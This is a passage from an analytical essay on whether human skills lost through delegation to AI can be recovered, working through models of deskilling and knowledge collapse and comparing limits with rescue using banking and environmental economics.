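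With AI, the feedback could come from lost practice. People who are worse at a job than an AI have a reason to delegate it, so they get less practice and become worse still. Sahoo's simulation assumed that recovery was impossible, but the models below include it, so we can work out how long recovery would take and what might prevent it.

### Delegating to better and better AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a society with three numbers between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is how capable the AI is compared with a human expert. Capability changes according to

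dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn at a basic speed a, but only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H) and faster if they already know something (H + e). The constant e, set at 0.01, represents what education could still teach people who had lost the skill completely. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at speed b and increases with delegation.

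Delegation follows an equation of its own:

dD/dt = g(K − H)D(1 − D) + cD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and g measures how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy each other, and c measures how strongly. A fall in H therefore leads to more delegation, which lowers H further.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, starting with a capability of about 0.8. When K was below 0.8, people kept a capability above 0.8. With better AI they lost most of it:

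| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The fall is steepest near K = 0.85, so Park and colleagues call this the critical threshold. The threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they change their other assumptions. It also depends on chance events in the simulation. In the equations alone, a fully competent society that delegates almost nothing remains stable until K reaches 1.

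Requiring people to do some work without AI helps preserve their capability, though less than the paper's abstract might suggest. According to the abstract, 20 per cent mandatory practice preserves 92 per cent more capability than the baseline. In the simulation with K at 0.9, this raises final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full competence. People need 40 per cent practice to stay above half. Unplanned AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. Capability ends at 0.13 if the AI is perfectly reliable, compared with 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

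Park and colleagues also tested the hope that people will use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. This raised total capability slightly while AI was good at only one of two skills, but people lost both skills once AI was good at both.

### How long recovery takes

Park and colleagues describe the loss as practically irreversible. They calculate that with a = 0.05, a society with no capability left would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full competence, even if it gave up AI completely. They add that after a decade of delegating, a society would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equation gives much shorter recovery times.

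If people stop using AI, D is zero and the forgetting term disappears:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)

Solving this for the time t that people need to get from zero to a capability of H gives

t = ln[(H + e) / (e(1 − H))] / [a(1 + e)]

For H = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.51/0.005, or 102. Its natural logarithm is 4.63, and dividing by 1.01 gives 4.58. Recovery to half of full competence therefore takes about 4.6/a, or 92 time units when a is 0.05.

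The figure of 2,000 is 1/(a × e), or 100/a, which is calculated as if people kept learning at their very slow starting speed. But in this model learning speeds up as people know more, and at first H + e doubles about every 14 time units. The paper elsewhere gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is almost exactly the result of the formula above if people start with a capability of 0.01 instead of zero.

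Converting this to years is harder because Park and colleagues do not state the unit of time for *a*. They estimate *a* at 0.013 from the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. If the unit is a year, recovery from zero to half takes about 350 years, with a margin of error from 120 to 570 years. Recovery is therefore still slow under the corrected formula.

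However, the same data imply that people lose capability very slowly. The estimate of b is 0.004, so a society that delegated everything would lose about 0.4 per cent of its capability a year. Park and colleagues put average capability in the richer countries at about 0.64 in 2003. After a decade of total delegation it would be 0.61, and if people then gave up AI, it would return to 0.64 in about eight years. Capability would fall to 0.01 only after more than 1,000 years of total delegation. Recovery would take centuries only after an even longer decline.

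The simulations use much faster rates, with a at 0.05 and b at 0.03. That forgetting rate is close to the 0.02 a week that Park and colleagues derive from the Polish endoscopists. If a time step is a week, recovery from zero to half takes less than two years. A hospital can't use the model to estimate how long it would need to rebuild a skill, because the answer ranges from under two years to several centuries depending on which of the paper's numbers it uses.

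### The trap depends on continued delegation

If a government fixed the share of work that people delegate, then with the simulation's rates, capability would settle at 85 per cent if they delegated a fifth, 41 per cent if they delegated half, and below 1 per cent if they delegated four-fifths. The simulated practice rule gives better results than this, probably because the simulation assumes that AI can do only about 70 per cent of tasks. At each fixed share, people would reach the same level whether they started as experts or with no skill, so the equation for capability has no tipping point of its own.

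The model has a tipping point only when people choose how much to delegate. Once they have lost their skill, AI is always better than they are, so they choose to keep delegating and never get the practice they need to recover. The model does not show that they would be unable to relearn if they stopped. Whether they could stop depends on how entrenched the AI is and whether anyone has the authority to withdraw it.

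Capability would be impossible to recover if e were exactly zero, meaning that no teachers, books or courses were left. Even a very small e makes recovery possible, though slower. If e were 0.001 instead of 0.01, recovery from zero to half would take 6.9/a instead of 4.6/a. The model may still be too optimistic because it keeps e constant, whereas teachers retire and manuals go out of date. Park and colleagues sensibly recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

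### A threshold that AI passed in 2023

To see how close AI is to the threshold, Park and colleagues divide its scores on four tests by those of human experts and take the average. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scores 0.57, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 0.86, just above the threshold. A more sceptical estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its average to 0.83, but GPT-4o passed the threshold easily in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025.

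If a time step is a week, 200 steps from GPT-4's release end in January 2027, and doctors and lawyers should already have lost most of their ability to work without AI. The studies of endoscopists and patent lawyers show no such loss. If a step is a year, the collapse could take until the 23rd century, and nobody will be able to test the prediction soon.

The prediction might also have failed because test scores measure K poorly. Park and colleagues say the scores may overstate how well AI does real work. Professional rules and habits may also have kept people from delegating as much as the model predicts. Either way, a regulator couldn't use a score of 0.85 as a trigger for emergency action.

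The PISA data can't confirm the threshold either, because no country's scores collapsed. The model explains about 95 per cent of the variation in scores with three adjustable numbers, but the scores changed only gradually over that period. Straight lines fit them even more closely, though they need 30 numbers. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from their equations and that nobody has observed it.

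### Why an employer might let skill disappear

An employer could push workers past a tipping point knowingly. Caosun and Aral, whose equation for skill appeared earlier, show how this could happen when AI helps novices more than experts. In the general version of their model, a worker's output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

As before, S is skill, u is how intensively the worker uses AI, and α is the AI's basic usefulness. The new parameter, β, is how much the AI's usefulness depends on the worker's own skill. It was 1 in the earlier examples. When β is much lower, the least skilled workers gain most from AI, so they use it most and practise least.

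Caosun and Aral illustrate this case with α = 2.5, β = 0.3, γ = 1 and a potential skill of 5. With these values, a manager who cares only about current output sets the intensity of AI use, u, at 1.25 minus 1.75 times the worker's skill as a share of their potential, within the range 0 to 1. A worker at 40 per cent of their potential uses AI at an intensity of 0.55. At that intensity, skill moves towards 45 per cent, so the manager gradually reduces AI use and the worker eventually becomes fully skilled. A worker at 30 per cent uses AI at an intensity of 0.725 and moves towards 27.5 per cent, so the manager increases AI use and the worker ends up with no skill. The tipping point between these outcomes is one-third of potential.

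Patient managers use less AI, so the tipping point is lower for them. A worker might therefore become an expert if they decided how much AI to use themselves, but lose all their skill under a manager who expects to move on in three years. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of managers' pay to the later skills of the people they supervised, much as some companies delay share awards to discourage short-term thinking.

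Even a patient employer may neglect skills that workers can take elsewhere. Singh and colleagues point out that part of the benefit of preserving such skills goes to the worker or their next employer. A software engineer in a city with many employers can refuse to work in a way that erodes their programming skills, but one in a town with a single employer has less choice.

Workers who fall below this tipping point can still recover by practising without AI. At the example's learning rate of 0.1 a year, a worker who has fallen to 20 per cent of their potential would need about 1.8 years without AI to get back above one-third. After that, even the short-sighted manager would start reducing the worker's AI use, and skill would keep rising. A temporary rule requiring practice without AI could therefore raise skill permanently.

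### How private effort feeds shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies the same idea to the knowledge that a whole community shares. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the particular patient. Doctors who work hard on a difficult case learn about both. They make the effort mainly to help their patient, but their colleagues also benefit from what they learn about the disease.

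In this model, agentic AI gives people advice about their particular case. Suppose a doctor has an 80 per cent chance of understanding the disease correctly and a 60 per cent chance of understanding the patient's situation. If treatment works only when both are right, it works 48 per cent of the time. Extra study that raises the 60 per cent to 80 would raise the success rate by 16 percentage points. But if AI has already raised the 60 per cent to 90, and study can add only five more points, studying raises the success rate by four points. Many doctors would reasonably decide not to do the extra study, and their colleagues would not benefit from what those doctors might have learned.

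People also have less reason to study when there is less general knowledge. If the doctor's chance of understanding the disease fell from 80 per cent to 40, knowing more about the patient would be worth half as much.

General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes. New diseases appear, for example, and old treatments stop working. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge, X, by how precise it is. From one period to the next it changes according to

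1/(next period's X) = 1/(X + L) + s

L is how much everyone's effort adds to knowledge each period, and s is how fast the world changes. If s is 0.1 and L is 5, knowledge stays at 5. If AI makes people less diligent and L falls to 2, knowledge settles at about 3.6, provided that people don't reduce their effort further as knowledge declines.

Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less of what they learn. *The Capability Transfer* reports that at its peak in 2014, Stack Overflow, a public help forum for programmers, received more than 200,000 new questions a month. It received 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots but accelerated after ChatGPT's release. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a critical appraisal of the model, points out that some of the reasoning once shared there may have moved to private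 chats and company websites. Programmers may therefore be learning as much as before but sharing less of it publicly.

### When collapse becomes stable

Whether declining knowledge recovers depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which economists measure by elasticity. If the elasticity of effort is 4, a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4 per cent, and a 10 per cent fall reduces it by about a third.

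Acemoglu and colleagues prove that 4 is the critical value, and a simple case shows why. If general knowledge is already very low and falls to a quarter of its level, the reward for effort in the model falls by half. But people can maintain the new level with one-sixteenth of the previous effort.

| Elasticity of effort | Effort after the reward halves | What happens to knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One-eighth | It grows again |
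| 4 | One-sixteenth | Borderline case |
| 5 | One thirty-second | It keeps falling |

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge to a lower stable level, and knowledge recovers if people stop using the AI. Above 4, zero knowledge becomes a stable state too. A tipping point separates it from a second stable state with plenty of knowledge, and a community that falls below the tipping point will decline to zero. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high-knowledge state falls until the two meet and disappear, after which knowledge collapses from any starting level.

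An elasticity of 4 is very high compared with ordinary work, where most estimates of how much people change their hours when their pay changes are below 1. People might give up studying more readily than they give up paid hours, particularly if an AI offers the answer immediately, but an elasticity above 4 across a whole economy would still be surprising.

In their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI advice can make people better off because it improves their decisions by more than the loss of general knowledge worsens them. Once the advice becomes accurate enough, the loss outweighs the improvement.

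### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-stage policy for communities that could fall into the trap. The government first suppresses AI advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge grows. Once general knowledge is high enough, the government allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level best for long-run welfare.

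Suppose the tipping point is at 40 with unrestricted AI, 25 with capped AI and 15 with no AI. A community whose knowledge has fallen to 20 would continue to decline under the cap alone. A moratorium would raise its knowledge above 25, after which the cap would be enough. But if knowledge had already fallen to 10, even a complete ban would come too late, because people would have too little reason to learn.

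This means the loss is reversible for longer than it appears. A community can pass the tipping point for life with AI and still be well above the one for life without it. Even falling below the lower tipping point might not be final. In the model, pooling knowledge more effectively lowers the tipping point, so a community at 10 might recover if it merged its records and research with those of its neighbours.

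The rescue would still be difficult to carry out. A government would have to know how much general knowledge was left, which is harder to measure than a bank's cash. People's decisions might even improve for a while as their knowledge declined. The moratorium would also remove AI advice when people were least able to manage without it. A hospital could hardly tell its patients that their treatment would be worse for ten years so that its doctors could relearn medicine.

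The best cap on accuracy leaves little room for error. In very large communities, it approaches 1/α of the accuracy that causes collapse, where α describes how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. The trap exists only if α is below 1.25, so the best cap would be more than 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse. A cautious regulator would probably want a lower cap because the numbers are so uncertain.

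### AI that produces knowledge itself

The basic model assumes that only people add to general knowledge. AI systems already add to it as well, for example by predicting protein structures or finding proofs that a computer can check. Kallel and El Louadi call this assumption the model's most vulnerable one, but Acemoglu and colleagues drop it in an extension.

They find that knowledge can then no longer settle at zero. In the numerical example, if AI adds 1 each period and people add nothing, knowledge settles at about 2.7, compared with 5 when people alone added 5. Even if AI added only 0.1, knowledge would settle at almost 1, because a small stock needs little upkeep.

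Even if AI adds to public knowledge, a community could still get stuck at a low level of knowledge, and more accurate AI advice would still reduce what people contribute. MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), says that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is very strong. In another extension of the model, AI helps people share what they know, but this prevents the decline only if sharing improves fast enough as AI becomes more accurate.

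The extension assumes that knowledge from AI is as useful to people as their own. This may be reasonable for a protein structure that a laboratory can test. But if AI developed a new theory of a disease that no doctor understood, human capacity might collapse even though knowledge did not. Patients might get excellent treatment while doctors lost the ability to check it.

### Missing generations

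In the basic model, each generation lives for one period and its members are all alike. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts who teach and correct others. A semi-retired surgeon may examine trainees out of professional pride or concern for younger colleagues, and AI advice about individual patients does not weaken those motives. Robbins borrows the idea from anthropology. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and they help younger generations survive and learn.

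Robbins points out that even a few such experts would have the same mathematical effect as knowledge from AI. They would keep adding to knowledge when everyone else had stopped, so it could not fall to zero. Robbins therefore proposes senior posts in medicine, law and other fields for people who check AI's output and use its mistakes to improve standards and training.

This is a good objection to the idea of total collapse, but older experts may give a profession only a few decades to respond. If newcomers stop learning, the supply of experts will run out, as in the radiology department described earlier. *The Capability Transfer* estimates when such a shortage could start to hurt a firm. In its main scenario, the firm has enough senior staff to avoid losing output until 2032. The share of its work left undone then reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050.

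The dates are uncertain because the model assumes a rate at which firms adopt AI and has no data on how fast AI learns tacit knowledge. The firm can avoid the shortage by giving juniors work that AI can't do and making them responsible for it.

### An elasticity that nobody has measured

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the whole result depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. This elasticity probably varies a lot between occupations. Doctors and engineers have to keep learning because of licences, legal liability and their reputations, but someone who manages their own savings can stop learning about finance as soon as an AI gives good advice. If so, knowledge might collapse in some fields and survive in others.

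Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where years of compulsory training keep doctors from reducing their effort too far. This suggests that requiring regular learning would be a simpler policy than capping AI accuracy. The requirement could bring a profession's elasticity below 4, and its members could then use very accurate AI without falling into the trap, although they would still lose some general knowledge.

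Kallel and El Louadi doubt that a cap could work, because no company wants to make its product worse, accuracy is hard to define, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to accept an international limit. They think individual professions might still restrict certain kinds of advice, but they would rather strengthen universities, professional bodies and public archives, which each country can do on its own. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, in their basic model, better sharing of human knowledge always makes people better off.

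Among other tests, Kallel and El Louadi propose checking whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing knowledge. The result would be worth knowing, but it would not test the original equations, which treat AI's accuracy as fixed.

Many firms introduce AI to some teams before others, so researchers could estimate how people's effort responds to AI by comparing how much each team adds to public archives and documentation before and after it gets access. They would have to check whether people had merely moved their discussions somewhere private, and follow the teams for years, because people may respond differently once new habits and professional rules have developed.

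## How to weigh limits against rescue when damage may be permanent

Governments and employers can't wait for researchers to measure that elasticity, because they are already deciding how much to delegate without knowing whether people could recover the capacities they lose. A limit imposes a burden every year, even if the danger never appears. Relying on rescue requires little until something goes wrong, but the rescue may then fail. Economists have studied this choice in banking, where rescue often works, and in environmental policy, where it often doesn't.

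### Cleaning up after a crash

Before 2008, the dominant view in finance was that governments should clean up after a crash rather than restrain borrowing beforehand. Economists call this the Greenspan doctrine, after Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. Its supporters thought restraints were blunt, costly and unpredictable. A rescue is easier to target because a government acts only once a crisis has begun.

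Jeanne and Korinek examined the doctrine in a model where borrowers all run short at the same time. People borrow in one period without knowing what they will earn in the next. If they earn little, they need to borrow more, but lenders will advance only a fraction φ of the market price of their assets, so they spend less. Asset prices then fall, and they can borrow even less. If φ is 0.5, a shortfall of 1 cuts spending by 1, then by another 0.5, then by 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. In general, spending falls by 1/(1 − φ) for each unit of shortfall. No single borrower can move the price, so each ignores the harm their debt does to the others and borrows too much.

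In Jeanne and Korinek's model, the government can restrict debt beforehand or help afterwards with money from people outside the group, and they find that it should generally do both. A mild limit does borrowers little harm and makes crises less severe, while a modest rescue helps people when they need money most. Using only one means pushing it until its drawbacks become large. In the paper's numerical illustration, limits provide about a third of the benefit of the best policy and rescue provides the rest, but these shares don't show how important limits are in any real economy.

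The Greenspan doctrine is correct in a few special cases. Limits are unnecessary if the rescue does not reward people for having borrowed, and either the rescue costs nothing or one borrower's shortfall does not hurt the others. The version Jeanne and Korinek published in 2020 adds a third case, in which a lender of last resort makes a promise so credible that no crisis starts. A trusted guarantee of bank deposits comes close to this, but nobody can guarantee a supply of surgeons in the same way.

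In the model, the less rescue the government can provide, the tighter the best limit on debt. This supports the argument that limits matter more for AI than for banking. But limits do not fully make up for the missing rescue. In the illustration, they provide only about a third of the possible benefit when no rescue is available. A country that can't replace lost skills should therefore limit delegation more strictly, but it should also try to make rescue possible, for example by training a reserve. With a good reserve, it could relax some of the limits.

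### Nobody relies on a bailout that isn't coming

The lack of a rescue also removes one reason for limits. Jeanne and Korinek calculate the best tax on borrowing when borrowers harm each other through falling asset prices. The tax also has to correct moral hazard, because borrowers take on too much debt if they expect the government to pay part of it. If they expect no bailout, the tax has to correct only the first problem.

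A government without a rescue might therefore need a lower tax but a tighter cap. The tax has to outweigh whatever tempts people to borrow, including the hope of a bailout, while a cap works regardless of what they expect. For example, suppose hospitals should read 20 per cent of their scans without AI if they can call on a national team of radiologists, and 30 per cent if they can't. A smaller fine might be enough to enforce the higher requirement, because a hospital that neglected its staff would have to bear the consequences itself.

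People can also take risks because they wrongly believe a rescue is possible. The American weapons agency dropped its plan to develop a substitute for Fogbank because it was confident it could make the original again. An employer who expects a future AI to retrain staff within weeks might similarly let their skills fade. This could be worse than moral hazard in banking, since the employer would take the extra risk and get no rescue. Regular drills without AI would help correct such beliefs before an emergency.

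Bailouts of AI suppliers could bring back ordinary moral hazard. If thousands of hospitals relied on one supplier, a government might feel it had to save the company from bankruptcy. Investors could then let the supplier take bigger financial risks, and hospitals would have less reason to prepare an alternative. Public money would keep the AI running but would not preserve or restore the skills of the doctors who used it.

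Jeanne and Korinek find that a government that sets borrowing limits correctly doesn't need to promise less help in a crisis, because the limits stop borrowers from responding to generous help by taking on too much debt. Economists often recommend such promises to make people more careful beforehand. The same reasoning suggests that if a government had enforced a minimum of practice, it could send its emergency radiologists to any hospital that needed them, without having to let patients suffer to make other hospitals more careful.

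Jeanne and Korinek also find that a bailout fund can help borrowers by pooling their individual risks, but not when they all run short of money at once. A shared team of radiologists would likewise help hospitals whose AI systems fail on different days, but not hospitals that all use the same faulty model.

### Evasion does more damage without a rescue

Strict rules for banks drive some lending to "shadow banks", firms that do similar business outside the rules. If this makes limits less effective, Jeanne and Korinek recommend promising smaller rescues. Borrowers who expect less help will be more careful, even if the rules don't reach them.

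The prospect of rescue can also make banks more willing to follow rules. Farhi and Tirole (2020) argue in *Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation* that bank regulation and public support complement each other. A bank that wants emergency loans and insured deposits has a reason to accept supervision in return.

If no rescue is possible, a regulator who limits delegation to AI cannot encourage compliance by offering rescue or threatening to withhold it. A company that complies only on paper therefore loses no claim to future help. Evasion is likely to be more harmful than in banking, because the regulator has no way besides the limits to make the company careful.

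A shared reserve would give regulators some of this influence. They could offer its help cheaply to hospitals whose staff did well in tests without AI, and charge the others more. Refusing help altogether would punish patients, and hospitals would probably not believe a threat to do so. A threat to send the team immediately and bill the hospital afterwards would be more credible.

### What financial rescue leaves unrepaired

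The contrast with finance is easy to exaggerate. A central bank can restore depositors' access to their money in a weekend, but the economy may never return to its pre-crisis path. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, studied a large set of countries at all income levels and found that output losses from financial crises were highly persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises.

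In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), Cerra and Saxena put the lasting loss of output at about 5 per cent after a balance of payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign currency), 10 per cent after a banking crisis and 15 per cent after both together. Growth returned to its usual rate, but output stayed below its earlier trend. Suppose an economy produces 100 and would normally grow by 3 per cent a year. After ten years it would produce 134 without a crisis, but only 121 if a banking crisis had permanently cut its output by 10 per cent. To catch up in that time, it would have to grow by about 4.1 per cent a year after the fall.

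Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 such crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. They compare output in the first four years of each crisis with its earlier trend. In high-income countries, the median total shortfall was almost 32 per cent of a year's output, or about 8 per cent a year. In poorer countries, it was about 11 per cent. Governments also spent a median of about 7 per cent of a year's output on repairing their banks. All this happened despite extensive emergency lending.

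These figures do not measure how badly rescue fails, because nobody can observe how much worse the same crises would have been without it. Laeven and Valencia also warn that other shocks may have caused some of the losses, and that the size of each loss depends on how one calculates the trend. If a country had been growing unsustainably fast before a crisis, its old trend would exaggerate its loss. Cerra and Saxena answer a similar objection by saying that countries do not typically have a boom before a crisis.

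The database also leaves out some of the most successful rescues. Laeven and Valencia don't count the American bank failures of 2023 as a systemic crisis, because early action stopped the runs from spreading. Emergency lending during that episode peaked at about 1 per cent of US bank liabilities. Rescue helps an economy much less once its banks have made large losses.

Rescuers also have trouble telling these situations apart. Laeven and Valencia suggest that some governments rely on emergency loans for too long because they can't tell whether a bank is short of cash or insolvent. A hospital manager could have the same difficulty telling doctors who are out of practice from those who never learned the skill.

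Rescue in finance and rescue of human capacity differ in degree. Financial rescue very quickly restores part of what a crisis would destroy. Rescue of human capacity may restore a smaller share and take longer. How much smaller that share must be before limits become worthwhile depends on the costs, the probabilities and what people can learn in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

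A decision-maker who can't undo a mistake has a reason to wait for more information. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry showed how to include this reason in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Preserving a wilderness has option value because a government can still build there if it later finds that few people care about the land, but can't get the wilderness back if it develops it and later finds that it was precious.

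Suppose a country is deciding how far its hospitals should delegate diagnosis to AI over two periods. The country gains 10 in each period from full delegation and 6 from limited delegation. There is a 20 per cent chance that human diagnosticians will be essential in the second period, for instance because the AI has a flaw that no supplier can fix. If they are essential and the country delegated fully in the first period, their skills will be gone and the country will lose 60. A rescue can recover a share r of that loss.

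Full delegation in both periods brings 20 minus the expected loss, which is 20 per cent of 60(1 − r). The total is therefore

20 − 12(1 − r) = 8 + 12r

Limited delegation in both periods yields 12 whatever happens. If the country must choose one policy for both periods, limits are better when 12 is more than 8 + 12r, or when r is below one-third.

The country does better if it can limit delegation first and decide again once it knows whether it needs the diagnosticians. It gains 6 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80 per cent chance of learning that full delegation is safe, which brings 10, and a 20 per cent chance of having to keep the limits, which brings 6. The expected total is

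6 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 15.2

This is more than 8 + 12r whenever r is below 0.6. If a rescue would restore half of the loss, having no limits is therefore better than permanent limits but worse than temporary ones. If no rescue is possible, the best policy without a second decision yields 12, so being able to decide later adds 3.2.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* sets out three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the country already knew it would need the diagnosticians, it would keep them. If it could replace them overnight, it could delegate without worrying. If it would learn nothing by waiting, the threshold would fall from 0.6 back to one-third.

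The opportunity to learn may be the least likely of these conditions to hold for AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But people may be able to learn how AI affects diagnosticians only if some diagnosticians rely on it. If every hospital in a country limited AI, people there could reach the second period knowing little more than they did at the start.

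Trials in a few places could solve this problem. If some hospitals delegate fully, others can watch what happens to the doctors there. A trial that also measured how quickly those doctors regained their skills would give the country an estimate of r before it had to rely on a rescue.

Even when option value exists, it may matter less than the basic estimates. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but estimating the forests' ordinary value correctly mattered considerably more. The diagnostic example is also sensitive to its basic estimates. If the harm from losing the diagnosticians were 30 instead of 60, limiting first would be better only if r were below 0.2.

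### How one hospital's choice affects another's rescue

The share that a rescue can restore, r, depends on how many hospitals have delegated fully, because a hospital can borrow diagnosticians only from neighbours that have kept theirs. The numbers in the example can be read as gains to each of many hospitals, with r assumed to equal the share of hospitals that still have skilled diagnosticians. If 10 per cent delegate fully, r is 0.9, and each hospital that delegates fully can expect a total of 18.8, while each that limits AI first can expect 15.2.

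Other hospitals will notice the difference and delegate too. They will stop only when 40 per cent have delegated, because r will then be 0.6 and both policies will bring 15.2. By then nobody is better off than if every hospital had limited AI at first, because the hospitals have weakened each other's rescue enough to cancel the whole benefit of early delegation.

The best share of hospitals delegating fully is 20 per cent. Those hospitals can expect 17.6 each and the others 15.2, for an average of 15.68. A regulator could reach this share by limiting permits for full delegation, or by charging a fee of 2.4 to each hospital that delegates fully. The fee equals the harm that one more such hospital does to the others by making their rescue less complete.

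This is very similar to the problem of borrowers who ignore their effect on asset prices, and it doesn't depend on anyone expecting a government bailout. It gives regulators a reason to limit how many institutions give up a skill at once, even if any one of them could do so safely. The example leaves out what it costs a hospital to lend its staff, and including that cost would lower the best share further. It also assumes that faults appear only after hospitals have decided whom to keep.

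### When limits have permanent costs too

Limits can also do permanent damage. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two kinds of irreversibility that favour opposite policies. Pollution may cause permanent harm, which is a reason to act early. But preventing pollution may require equipment that is useless for anything else, which is a reason to wait, because the money can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

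Limiting AI can cause permanent losses. A patient might die because a hospital couldn't use a better diagnostic AI, or a country might lose an industry to a rival and never regain it. Suppose that limiting delegation in the first period of the diagnostic example forfeits a permanent benefit worth 5. The expected total from limiting first then falls from 15.2 to 10.2, which is better than full delegation only if r is below about 0.18. Keeping the limits in both periods would bring only 7, which is less than full delegation would bring even without any rescue.

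The result also depends heavily on the probability that people will prove essential. The table shows how poor a rescue has to be before each policy beats full delegation.

| Chance that human diagnosticians prove essential | Limits in both periods | Limits first, then a decision | Limits first, with a permanent cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never better | Never better | Never better |
| 10% | Never better | r below 0.27 | Never better |
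| 20% | r below 0.33 | r below 0.60 | r below 0.18 |
| 40% | r below 0.67 | r below 0.77 | r below 0.56 |

People may therefore disagree about limits even if they agree about how well rescue works. Someone who thinks the chance of loss is 5 per cent should reject these limits even if lost skills could never return. Someone who thinks it is 40 per cent should accept temporary limits even if a rescue could restore three-quarters of the loss. But if the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, even a 5 per cent chance would justify limiting first whenever r was below about 0.86, or about 0.69 with the permanent cost.

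Pindyck stresses that these irreversibilities matter only because the future is uncertain. A government that knew every future cost and benefit would choose correctly and never want to reverse its decision. The reason to protect human capacity early is that bad news may come, such as the discovery of a hidden flaw in an AI that everyone uses, and the reason to delay costly limits is that good news may come, such as proof that doctors regain their skills within weeks.

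Sunk costs alone can justify a long wait. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers a policy that permanently ends emissions of a pollutant, at a cost that nobody can recover. An ordinary comparison would recommend the policy as soon as its expected benefits matched its cost. But the harm from the pollutant changes unpredictably, so it may soon fall. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the harm reaches a multiple of the ordinary threshold, given by

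γ/(γ − 1)

If the harm has no tendency to rise or fall, γ is

½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²)

Here ρ is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and fluctuations of 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the ordinary threshold. With fluctuations of 10 per cent, the multiple is about 1.4.

That result is a poor guide to skills that might collapse. In this version of the model, harm rises in proportion to pollution, so there is no tipping point to avoid. The policy is also completely irreversible, whereas a hospital could stop requiring unaided practice next month. Pindyck, describing work by the economist Charles Kolstad, notes that the effect of uncertainty can go either way when both the damage and the policy are partly irreversible.

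Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the irreversibility of policies often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of environmental damage. This is partly because governments find it hard to change rules once they have made them. Limits on AI would be easier to justify if they expired after a few years unless a legislature renewed them. But a supplier that wanted to escape the limits could then concentrate its lobbying on the renewal date. Publishing in advance the tests that would justify a renewal might make this harder.

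### How much to care about losses decades away

The diagnostic example gives gains in both periods equal weight. Most cost-benefit studies give later gains less weight, and the choice of discount rate can decide the result when damage takes decades to appear. Pindyck (2006) calculates that a benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent and $14 at 4 per cent.

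Suppose the second period in the example comes 25 years after the first, and the permanent cost is zero. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, limiting first is better only if r is below 0.39. At 4 per cent, r must be below about 0.04, so almost any rescue would justify full delegation. A fast loss of skill, or a high chance of needing it soon, would strengthen the case for limits.

Economists disagree about the right discount rate. One reason to discount is that people in the future may be richer, so an extra dollar would mean less to them. This is a weaker reason to discount deaths, and it fails if lost capacity makes future people poorer. Uncertainty about the rate also favours protecting the future. If 2 and 4 per cent are equally likely, the $100 in 50 years is worth about $26 today on average, more than the $23 at 3 per cent.

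Irreversibility alone cannot determine how much protection is worthwhile, because every loss is literally irreversible, even a wasted afternoon. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which defends a precautionary principle for irreversible harm. He argues that regulators should be willing to pay to keep options open, but that the amount should depend on the size of the possible loss and on what the precaution itself might irreversibly destroy. On this view, losing farriery would not justify much protection, but losing the last people able to restart a power grid might justify a great deal.

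### Making people pay after the harm

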